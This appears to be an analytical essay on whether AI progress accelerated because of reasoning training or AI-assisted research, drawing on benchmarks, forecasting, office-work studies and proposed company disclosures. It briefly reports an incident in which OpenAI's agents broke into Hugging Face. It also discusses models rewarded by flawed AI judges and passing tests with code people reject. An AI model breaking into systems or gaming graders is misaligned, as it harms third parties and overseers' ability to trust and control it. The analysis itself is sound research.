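Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a selected group of technology and cybersecurity companies. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, its own chart showed the new model behind Mythos Preview. Epoch's table has no entry for Mythos Preview.

The public scores for Anthropic's models show how such a delay affects a trend. From Opus 4.6 in February to Opus 4.8 on 28 May, the company's best public score on Epoch's index rose from 155.0 to 157.7, a rate of 9 points a year. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which raised the score to 162.5. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with additional safeguards for general use. Anyone watching only the public scores would have seen a slowdown that spring, while the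 internal scores were jumping.

A constant delay before release shifts the public curve to the right without changing its slope, while a growing delay makes the slope shallower. If a company's internal scores rise at a rate *S* and the delay grows by *d* years each year, public scores rise at about *S*(1 − *d*). For example, if internal scores rose 19 points a year and the delay grew by three months a year, public scores would rise about 14 points a year. This matches Epoch's figure but is only an illustration, because companies rarely say when they finish training a model.

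For the industry as a whole, the effect was small in the spring, because a competitor brought the public record to about the level of Mythos Preview within weeks. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and put Mythos Preview at about 161, which is 1.5 points above Epoch's line for 7 April. Todd had heard that this was slightly too high, because Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points. Such an error shifts or stretches the whole scale, so it doesn't affect the ratio of two slopes. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro sixteen days after Mythos Preview, and it scored 161.7.

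The disagreement also comes from comparing one company with an industry. On Epoch's public index, Anthropic's best models gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and 18.5 points a year from then to Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, counting only released models. During the second period, Anthropic went from about five points below Epoch's frontier line to about one point below it. Nearly a quarter of its gain in that period came from catching up with competitors, which it can't repeat now that it is nearly level with them.

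The two indexes probably also measure somewhat different skills. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Epoch's scores by subject are consistent with this. GPT-6 Astra leads overall and scores 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. An index weighted towards software would therefore show Anthropic further ahead. Todd recommends watching Anthropic's index because he thinks software matters most for whether AI can speed up its own development.

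### Todd's test for an acceleration

Todd tried to get around the weaknesses of any single index by combining benchmarks with other signs, including researchers' own productivity. Anthropic had asked 18 of its researchers whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague. One said yes, and four gave it an even chance with three more months of work on the tools around it. None had thought Opus 4.6 could do so. But Greenblatt estimated that labour productivity had really risen about 1.6 times instead of 4, which would speed up progress by only about 1.2 times. Opus 4.6, the best model that could have helped build Mythos Preview, could have given even less help.

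Revenue growth also sped up partly because of one company. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold throughout, so the total sped up partly because Anthropic made up more of it. The price of renting AI chips, which usually falls by about 30% a year, had risen 30% in four months. Companies should bid up the price of these chips if AI workers become nearly as useful as people, but popular coding tools would also raise both revenue and chip prices, whether or not they made research any faster.

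Todd concluded that it was too early to tell, and named five things to watch over the next three months:

- how long a task Mythos could complete 80% of the time on METR's tests
- whether the next one or two major releases were also above trend
- whether Anthropic's revenue kept up its faster growth
- whether better estimates of AI's help to researchers appeared
- whether chip prices kept rising

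The second is the most direct, and the answer depends on the index. On Epoch's index, the next major releases were GPT-5.5 Pro, 1.6 points above the trend line, and Fable 5, 0.5 points above it. Both are well within the range Epoch expects for a single model. On Anthropic's index, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend, and Mythos 5 and Opus 5 were above it. By Todd's test, the models released that summer support at most an acceleration at Anthropic, and they leave open whether it was more than the single jump in April.

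## Whether tasks that cannot be checked automatically also improved faster

Almost all the evidence for both speed-ups comes from tasks that a program can check, the kind developers use for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If that training caused the speed-up, progress should have sped up most in mathematics and code, and much less in contracts, reports and designs. If research as a whole went faster, it should have produced better data, base models and training methods, and nearly every skill should have benefited.

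Each skill's rate of improvement is best compared with its own earlier rate, because equal gains on different tests need not be equal progress. As *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* explains, a score only loosely related to an ability can still show which of two test-takers is better, but it is a poor guide to how much better. The rate of improvement on the ECI after April 2024 was 1.85 times the earlier rate. For tasks that cannot be checked automatically, the same ratio should be near 1 if reinforcement learning was the whole cause and its benefits stayed within checkable tasks, and nearer 1.85 if faster research was the cause.

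### Why the two predictions overlap

Reinforcement learning may help with tasks outside its training set. A model that has learned to reread a question and go back over its mistakes can do the same when it drafts a contract. Early evidence on how far these habits transfer is mixed. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on most of Epoch's benchmarks, but R1 gained little at repairing real software.

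Developers can also extend the method to work with no single right answer. In rubric-graded training, a second language model marks each attempt against a list of criteria, such as whether a report answers the client's question. The results depend on how good the marker is, and accurate marking is difficult. The Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, uses human judges. Its makers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, also built an AI judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on older models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%.

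The judge did rank the models in almost the right order, and training mostly requires a correct ranking, because an attempt's advantage depends only on how it compares with the model's other attempts. But training would also reinforce any fault the judge overlooked. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A judge that looked only at the picture would have rewarded this work.

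AI-assisted research, like reinforcement learning, may favour tasks that can be checked automatically, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. It could therefore be the cause even if only mathematics and code sped up. Reinforcement learning could be the cause even if everything sped up, if its gains transferred well to tasks that cannot be checked automatically.

### What Epoch's measures leave out

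Epoch AI found that AI progress accelerated, but it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. The three measures that accelerated (the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index) mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately worked on and where programs can easily verify answers.

None of Epoch's four measures shows whether tasks that cannot be checked automatically also improved faster. The ECI includes some tests on other subjects, but it gives only a single score, so it can't show whether results on those tests improved at a different rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, also consists of programming problems. Progress on it did not accelerate, though both reinforcement learning on code and a general speed-up in research should have helped. Its early record is short, so this is only weak evidence against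 either explanation.

### The same code with two kinds of marker

The cleanest comparison has different graders mark the same work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in the test to review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code, without telling them who or what had written each one. The five models date from June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

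Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR also showed them the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval counts as 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the automatic tests passed about 24 percentage points more of the models' work than the maintainers did. The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. Reinforcement learning on test results would produce roughly this pattern, since it trains models to pass tests, not to write code that people want to keep. But the difference in trend depends heavily on how METR calculates it.

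| Version of the comparison | Tests' yearly gain minus maintainers' | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 points | 5.5 |
| All five models, not adjusted | 15.5 points | 4.6 |
| Only models that led at their release | 4.1 points | 12.1 |
| Sphinx project only | 21.4 points | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn project only | −12.1 points | 10.0 |

In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. METR calls the overall result only weak evidence of a slower trend. Going by the maintainers' reasons for rejecting code, most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, such as following a project's style, which the tests don't measure. Either the training carried over to style or Anthropic found another way to reward good style.

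The record starts too late to show whether the rate of improvement changed in 2024. Only one of the five models came out before o1-preview, so there is no earlier rate to compare with.

### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting has a longer record. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs ForecastBench, which gives models 500 questions about future events every two weeks. Half come from data series, such as whether an inflation measure will rise, and half from prediction markets. A program can score every answer, but only weeks or months later, when the outcome is known, and one outcome is weak evidence of whether a 70% forecast was good. Developers could still train on past questions, so the method still partly applies to forecasting.

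The Institute uses a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, adjusted for how hard each question was. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for something that then happens scores 0.04, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.081 in October 2025, when *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) estimated the trend since GPT-4. Three months later, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reported on a more recent year.

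| Models compared | First score | Last score | Improvement a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.016 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to a preview of Grok 4.20 (October 2025) | 0.117 | 0.102 | 0.015 |

The Institute recalculates scores as more questions resolve, so scores in different rows are not directly comparable. The rates are more useful, and they are almost the same. If progress in forecasting had sped up 1.85-fold in April 2024, the rate in the second row should be about 0.021 a year.

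This apparent steadiness may be misleading, because GPT-4.5 did well on the market questions largely by repeating the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. This improves the score at the end of the first period and could hide a real speed-up afterwards. When models don't see the prices, their forecasts on market questions improve by 0.036 a year, more than twice the rate with prices. But that faster rate comes from a different ranking, not a later period, so it isn't evidence of acceleration either.

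Results from July 2026 suggest that forecasting may have begun to improve faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The trend in January had pointed to parity in November. If the whole gap of 0.017 closed between October 2025 and July 2026, it closed at about 0.023 a year, roughly 50% faster than before.

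That is probably too generous, because a difference too small to detect can still exist. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also searches for news and combines several models, a process its makers had refined since January. The comparison with people relies on forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024 on different questions. On each half of the test separately, AI systems caught up only about a month earlier than the January projections.

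Others doubt that AI has reached parity. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that the evidence for parity does not rule out chance or leakage, where a model finds the answer in material published after the question date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent who points out that with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the statistical point is sound.

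### Office work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of job task from a US Department of Labor catalogue. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and a 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

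Mertens and colleagues fitted the chance of success as

$$p = \sigma(\alpha + \delta R + \beta \log_{10} T)$$

where *R* is the model's release date in years, *T* is the human time for the task and σ again turns a number into a probability. *δ* is the yearly improvement, and *β*, which is negative, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The time in which horizons double is −*β* log₁₀(2)/*δ*. Mertens and colleagues found a *β* of about −0.27 and a doubling time of 2.7 months, which implies a *δ* of about 0.36.

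A doubling time of 2.7 months looks faster than METR's figure of about four months since 2023, mostly because the success curve is flat. When success hardly depends on task length, a small improvement lengthens the horizon a lot. Mertens and colleagues calculated a steeper slope (*β* = −1.08) from Kwa and colleagues' data, and with that slope the same yearly improvement would double horizons only every 11 months. This is a rough conversion between very different tasks, but it suggests that AI improved more slowly at office work than at METR's software tasks.

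The office data fit a steady trend, with no obvious jump when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. But six quarters of noisy ratings could easily hide a moderate jump, and the study begins in the quarter to which Epoch dates the ECI's break, so it has no earlier rate for comparison. Newer models also improved by broadly similar amounts across kinds of job. If the gains from reinforcement learning did not transfer to other kinds of work, computing and mathematics jobs should have improved more. However, the tasks only required answers of up to 700 words, with no files to edit or software to operate.

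OpenAI's GDPval includes fuller office work, such as the documents that professionals produce in 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In September 2025, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good or better 47.6% of the time, and that gains were accelerating. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDPval*, describe the improvement as roughly linear. Neither description shows what happened in 2024, because the results jump from GPT-4o to o3. *GDPval models could automate the U.S. economy by 2027* lists filling that gap as a next step. The missing models include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and possibly o1, and the date of the first speed-up depends on those releases.

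None of these studies provides a usable trend for writing. Much of the office work consists of documents, but the trends don't separate prose quality from whether a document served its purpose.

### Freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* began in October 2025, so it can only provide evidence about the second speed-up. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including 3D models, videos and floor plans. The median project took a human 11.5 hours. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's.

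The best system passed 2.5% of projects at launch, or about six. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, or 16.1% according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. The budget for each project also rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Newer models had better software too, including a second agent that criticised the work until the first had fixed it. The sixfold rise therefore reflects larger budgets and better software as well as better models.

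Scores near zero can also multiply when progress has not sped up. Scale Labs reported steady progress in head-to-head comparisons even while clients would have rejected almost all of the models' work, so part of the rise may come from gradually improving work becoming good enough to accept. Claude Opus 4.8 passed twice as many projects as Opus 4.6, although it was on Anthropic's old trend line. Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many as Opus 4.8, which suggests that Anthropic's jump in the spring extended to work that people judge. A larger model would explain this just as well as faster research would.

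METR's time horizon can't be applied to these projects, because success on them does not fall as the time a human needs rises. Models still can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some jobs that take people hours. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects, like GDPval's tasks, are well defined and fairly self-contained. None of these tests include vaguer work, where METR suspects that Anthropic's progress has sped up less.

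## Measurements that would tell the explanations apart

The two causes are hard to separate because each now works partly through the other. Reinforcement learning produced the coding agents that help researchers, and researchers use those agents to write tasks, graders and code for the next round of it. DeepSeek did this on a small scale when it had an older model write test cases for R1's training. Agents now do more, and according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one. If this year's reinforcement learning goes better than last year's, part of the reason may be last year's agents, which exist only because of earlier reinforcement learning.

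In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) of Forethought, a research organisation, separates two ways in which progress can speed up. AI can add research labour, or research can become easier, so that the same effort yields more than before. He gives reinforcement learning as an example of the second. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to raise their estimate of at least one of the two, and that the more they doubt AI added much labour, the more they should believe research became easier.

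### Why AI's share depends on the order of counting

Even perfect measurements of both causes would not give a single answer to how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Suppose a new training method alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast, and AI's help alone would make it 1.3 times as fast. If the effects multiply, progress is 1.95 times as fast with both, a gain of 0.95 over the old pace. AI's help accounts for 0.3 of that gain if it is counted first and 0.45 if it is counted second.

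| How AI's help is counted | What it adds | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| First, before the new method | 1 to 1.3, or 0.30 | 32% |
| Last, on top of the new method | 1.5 to 1.95, or 0.45 | 47% |
| Average of the two orders | 0.375 | 39% |

The range widens if the causes depend on each other. Suppose agents can do little without the new method, and the method soon runs out of good tasks unless agents write them. The method alone might then speed up progress by a factor of 1.2 and AI alone by 1.1, while both together still give 1.95. AI's share of the speedup would be 11% if it were added first and 79% if it were added last.

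METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration has the same ambiguity. If Anthropic's pace doubled, but would have been only 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help, then AI multiplied the pace by 1.67. That accounts for 80% of the gain if AI's help is counted last (from 1.2 to 2), but only 67% if it is counted first (from 1 to 1.67).

Counting AI's contribution last shows how much slower research would go if the agents disappeared tomorrow. Counting it first comes closer to showing what AI would have contributed had nobody invented reasoning models, which is hard to imagine and impossible to test. Researchers should therefore state which comparison their measurement makes.

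*METR Time Horizons* forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute. Outsiders can already check that forecast, and they can check whether models improve as fast on tasks that no program can grade as on other tasks. The other tests need more control over the models, the training or the researchers.

### Time horizons at a fixed token budget

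METR's time horizons aren't adjusted for how many tokens a model uses on a task. A tester could instead give every model, old and new, the same token allowance and fit the same curve. Agents' horizons would double six times in two years at a four-month pace, compared with about 3.4 times at the old seven-month pace. Extra thinking would explain the whole speed-up if horizons measured with the fixed allowance doubled only about 3.4 times in that period, and none of it if they still doubled six times.

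Slow progress at a fixed answer length would count against AI-assisted research as the main cause, because better methods should improve answers of any length. Fast progress would fit either explanation, because reinforcement learning also improves answers of a given length, though Ord found that this was the smaller part of the gain.

METR could run this test on its existing tasks, as long as the older models remain available. A cap might also help with the strongest models of 2026, whose horizons are now too long for METR's tasks to measure well. Under a tight cap, these models would fail more of the long tasks, and their horizons would fall back into the measurable range. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), already covers costs as well as trends, and it argues that the abilities that matter for AI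 research are getting harder to measure.

A fair budget is hard to set. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) limits total input and output tokens rather than time, because elapsed time mixes the model's speed with the speed of the test software, and a team of agents can use far more computation in an hour than one agent. But long sessions use up a token budget faster, because an agent normally rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, one session of 100 steps reads about 5 million tokens, while four sessions of 25 steps read about 1.3 million. The paper found that several shorter sessions can beat one long session on the same budget, partly because agents in long sessions stop too early. In one run, agents repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue.

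The best way to split a budget also varies between models. *Infrathon* (2026), a test of speeding up the software that AI runs on, compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs, giving agents equal time on graphics processors. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with short runs on three. Using the same split for every model could therefore favour one company's models. A fairer test would try several splits and report the best for each model.

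Testers often can't see all the tokens they need to count. The token counts in *Infrathon* leave out hidden reasoning, which is the quantity that grew with reasoning models. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use in coding tasks varies widely and is hard to predict, so some attempts will hit any cap by chance, and testers would need to run each task many times. A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model. A budget in dollars or operations would correct for that, but dollar prices include profit margins, and outsiders don't know how many operations a model uses.

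### Gains at fixed training compute

The equivalent test for training is to track algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a company needs to reach a given ability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes this among its proposed measures.

If reasoning training caused the speedup, efficiency should have jumped when it arrived, with growth returning to the old rate once companies had adopted it. AI-assisted research should instead keep efficiency growing faster, including in pre-training. Pre-training is the better place to look because it comes before reinforcement learning. Companies can pre-train on text that reasoning models wrote, but a clear acceleration in pre-training would still be hard to explain by reinforcement learning alone.

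*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pre-training improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same so that the figures can help pace development. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. Using more compute also lowers perplexity, so the data would need to include the compute used for each point.

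Chan and colleagues note that better algorithms, better data and larger training runs can all improve efficiency, even at a fixed score, and that the measure can't distinguish between them. Larger runs matter because some methods help more at larger scale. In a comparison they cite, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company's efficiency may therefore rise as its compute grows, even if its research is no better.

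A company could measure when its training recipes improved by taking the recipe from each quarter since 2023 and using it to train a model of the same modest size with the same compute. This would cost money for models nobody will use, although Chan and colleagues suggest saving some of it by concentrating on the stages after pre-training. The company would still need its records to find out who or what improved the recipes.

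DeepSeek's R1 and V3 already offer a rougher comparison for reasoning training, because they share a base model and differ mainly in what came after pre-training. In March 2025, METR found that R1 did not do substantially better than V3 on its tests of autonomous work. This fits R1's small gain at repairing software and suggests that the first version of the method added little to performance on long tasks. Repeating the comparison with a recent pair of models would show whether later reinforcement learning, with more software tasks, helps more with long tasks.

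Outsiders can also study small models. In July 2026, METR proposed an "expenditure horizon" to measure how well an AI agent optimises something. It illustrated the measure with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. Contests like this make it easier to see which improvements came from AI, but an idea that helps a tiny model may not help one thousands of times larger.

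### Laboratories that use AI to different degrees

If AI-assisted research is the cause, the companies that use AI most heavily in research should have sped up most, and only after they began doing so. If reasoning training is the cause, companies should have sped up when they adopted it, regardless of how much their researchers rely on agents. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, against 1.4 with all developers included, counts in favour of AI-assisted research only if Anthropic uses AI in research more than its rivals do and Anthropic's earlier scores are not too low.

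A common measure of AI use is still missing, though OpenAI has published one candidate. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% from September. The 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000 worth, up 105%. The gap between them grew from more than seven times to nearly ten times in a month. If spending brings results, teams with such heavy users should be pulling ahead of other teams in the same company. But spending might also rise because agents waste more tokens, and list prices are not what OpenAI pays to run its own models.

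Using OpenAI's data, Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If the same is true at other companies, their agents may be helping less than benchmark scores suggest. Naam largely leaves out Anthropic because it has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, but he notes that Google has also published data on real use.

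Even with good data, this comparison would be easy to misread. The companies that use AI most also tend to have more money, more chips and more experience with reinforcement learning. Methods spread between companies through papers and departing staff, and a company with weaker agents can train on the outputs of a rival's released models. METR found in June 2025 that the autonomous abilities of DeepSeek's latest models were about equal to those of the best models from late 2024. If a leading company used far more AI than a rival but stayed the same number of months ahead, that would count against AI-assisted research as the explanation, but the rival could also have kept pace by copying. There are only a handful of leading companies, so one unusual company could decide the result.

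Comparing teams inside one company avoids some of these problems, because the teams share money, models and methods. Agents succeed at some parts of research much more often than others. OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but completed only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. If AI's help matters, the kinds of work where agents succeed most should have sped up most.

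### Withholding AI from some teams

The direct way to measure how much AI helps is to run a trial that takes it away at random. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines precisely what such a trial would estimate. A fourfold gain means that a company would be equally well off if its technical staff had no help from AI but could work four hours for every hour that passed, without tiring. Those hours include meetings and thinking as well as coding.

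Chan and colleagues propose a fuller design, in which people alone, AI alone and people with AI attempt the same research tasks. They rate it only moderately feasible, because skilled researchers are expensive and results from different years are hard to compare. METR also found in its second trial with software developers that many people no longer want to work without AI, even on only some of their tasks, which would make this design harder to carry out.

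If a typical team produces about twice or half as much as the average team, then by a standard rule of thumb, a trial at a large company would need about 16 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of output. It would need about 112 in each for the same chance of detecting a 1.3-fold increase. Switching every team between working with and without AI would reduce these numbers, but teams would keep what they learned while using the agents.

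The teams without AI would also use tools and code that other teams had made with it, so the trial could understate how much AI helps. But people who have become used to agents may work worse without them than they did before agents existed, which would lead the trial to overstate it. Either way, the trial measures only what AI adds when everything else is already in place. A large effect in 2026 would show how much AI helps now, but very little about why progress sped up in 2024.

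OpenAI has tried a simpler substitute, asking researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Greenblatt's rule of thumb for how research speed depends on labour and compute converts these answers into estimated speed-ups.

| What the team would give up | Research speed without it | Speed-up that would make up for the loss |
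|---|---|---|
| 40% of headcount | 0.6 to the power 0.55, or 0.76 | 1.32 times |
| 30% of compute | 0.7 to the power 0.45, or 0.85 | 1.17 times |

If researchers believed that agents had doubled the speed of their research, they should have been willing to give up about 72% of their colleagues or 79% of their compute. Their answers suggest a much smaller gain, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. But the question was hypothetical. People may find it easier to picture losing an agent than losing most of a team, and three months is short enough that some would postpone the work that agents do best.

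### The pace while AI use is restricted

When a company temporarily limits its own use of AI, for example after a security incident, it provides a rough test of the two explanations. If AI assistance caused most of the speed-up, progress should slow during the restriction and recover afterwards. If reasoning training caused it, progress should continue at about the same pace.

A restriction on AI help would have to last a year to show clearly in the scores. Anthropic's models improved by about 13.6 points a year on the company's own index before the second speed-up. If AI's help now adds 0.8 times that pace, as METR's middle estimate implies, losing it for three months would reduce the gain by about 2.7 points, but the uncertainty interval for a single model is at least eight points wide. Over a year, the reduction would be about 11 points. Internal measures, such as the time from an idea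 to a finished experiment, would change sooner, but they would measure the speed of research and not whether the models improved.

Restrictions also tend to come with other changes. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, and that it grew faster after the company responded to the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. If capabilities had progressed more slowly that autumn, some of the slowdown would have come from researchers shifting their time to that work.

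An agreed slowdown could provide a better test, depending on its terms. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for one. If the companies limited training compute but not their researchers' use of AI agents, the pace afterwards would show how much progress depends on compute. Measuring what the agents contribute would require limiting them too. A company could learn most by changing compute and agent use one at a time and recording when it made each change.

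### What companies would have to disclose

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, many of which concern whether people can still oversee AI research. The table lists six that bear on the cause of the speed-up, with the researchers' ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive it is.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Another reason it might rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a given score (a fall is a gain) | moderate to high | low to moderate | better data, larger runs |
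| Staff views of their own productivity | high | low | people misjudge their gains |
| How researchers divide their time | moderate | low to moderate | new company priorities |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | moderate to high | moderate to high | hiring conditions, funding |
| How compute is divided between activities | moderate to high | high | more efficient training, customer demand |
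| Compute's share of research spending | high | moderate | bigger runs, dearer chips |

Compute's share of spending can be misleading on its own, because it can rise even when researchers use no more AI than before. A company that spends $4 billion on compute for research and $1 billion on everything else has a compute share of 80%. If it doubles its compute spending to train a bigger model, the share rises to 89%.

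The division of compute is probably the most useful of the six measurements. Figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning would show whether the cheap growth in reinforcement learning has ended, and when. Comparing the compute used by agents a company runs for its own staff with that used by agents it runs for customers would show whether AI's role in research was growing faster than the business. These figures are among those companies guard most closely, because they reveal a company's resources and how productively it uses them. Chan and colleagues note that many leading companies stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024, although the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure.

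To separate the two explanations, a company would need to disclose:

- the compute for pre-training and for reinforcement learning in each model, with the date training finished
- the efficiency of each stage over time, measured at the same compute
- spending on agents for research, by team
- which improvements AI proposed or carried out, and which people did

At least one company has data close to this. According to a description on thezvi, Anthropic gave METR access to information on past efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, the attribution of progress to specific staff, and internal documents on research that AI did autonomously.

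Anthropic cut much of the version that METR published because the details could help other developers go faster, and that reason applies especially to these figures. If a figure revealed which stage of training had improved fastest, rivals would know where to spend. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies, fearing government intervention, might understate how much research they have automated, and that outsiders would struggle to check. They suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, possibly with totals for the whole industry published, and that outside organisations collect the data by a common method. Industry totals would protect secrets but hide the differences between companies that make a comparison possible.

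OpenAI argues that companies should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026, METR published a list of broad questions about the acceleration of AI research that it thinks people need to understand to judge the risk of losing control of advanced AI. METR's conclusions about Anthropic are its first answers for a single company. They cover how fast abilities are improving, how much of the acceleration comes from AI, and whether anything is likely to stop further acceleration.

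These disclosures would give little warning. Chan and colleagues point out that many of their metrics record automation that has already happened. Progress may also be limited by one job that only people can do, such as choosing the direction of research. A company could then automate nearly everything else without speeding up much, and automating that last job would speed up progress a great deal while barely changing the metrics. So if automation rose but progress didn't speed up, that would be weak evidence that AI's help will never matter.

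The table sets out what each test should find if one explanation were the whole story.

| Test | If reasoning models are the cause | If AI-assisted research is the cause | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons at a fixed token budget | growth falls back towards the old pace, if longer thinking did most of the work | growth stays nearly as fast | METR or other outside testers |
| Gains at fixed training compute | one jump after pre-training, then the old rate | efficiency keeps growing faster, in pre-training too | AI companies; outsiders on small models |
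| Comparison of laboratories | each speeds up when it adopts reasoning training | the heaviest users of AI speed up most | outside researchers, with companies' data on use |
| Withholding AI from some teams | little difference between teams | teams without AI are much slower | AI companies |
| Pace while AI use is restricted | little change | progress slows, then recovers | AI companies, during a pause or slowdown |
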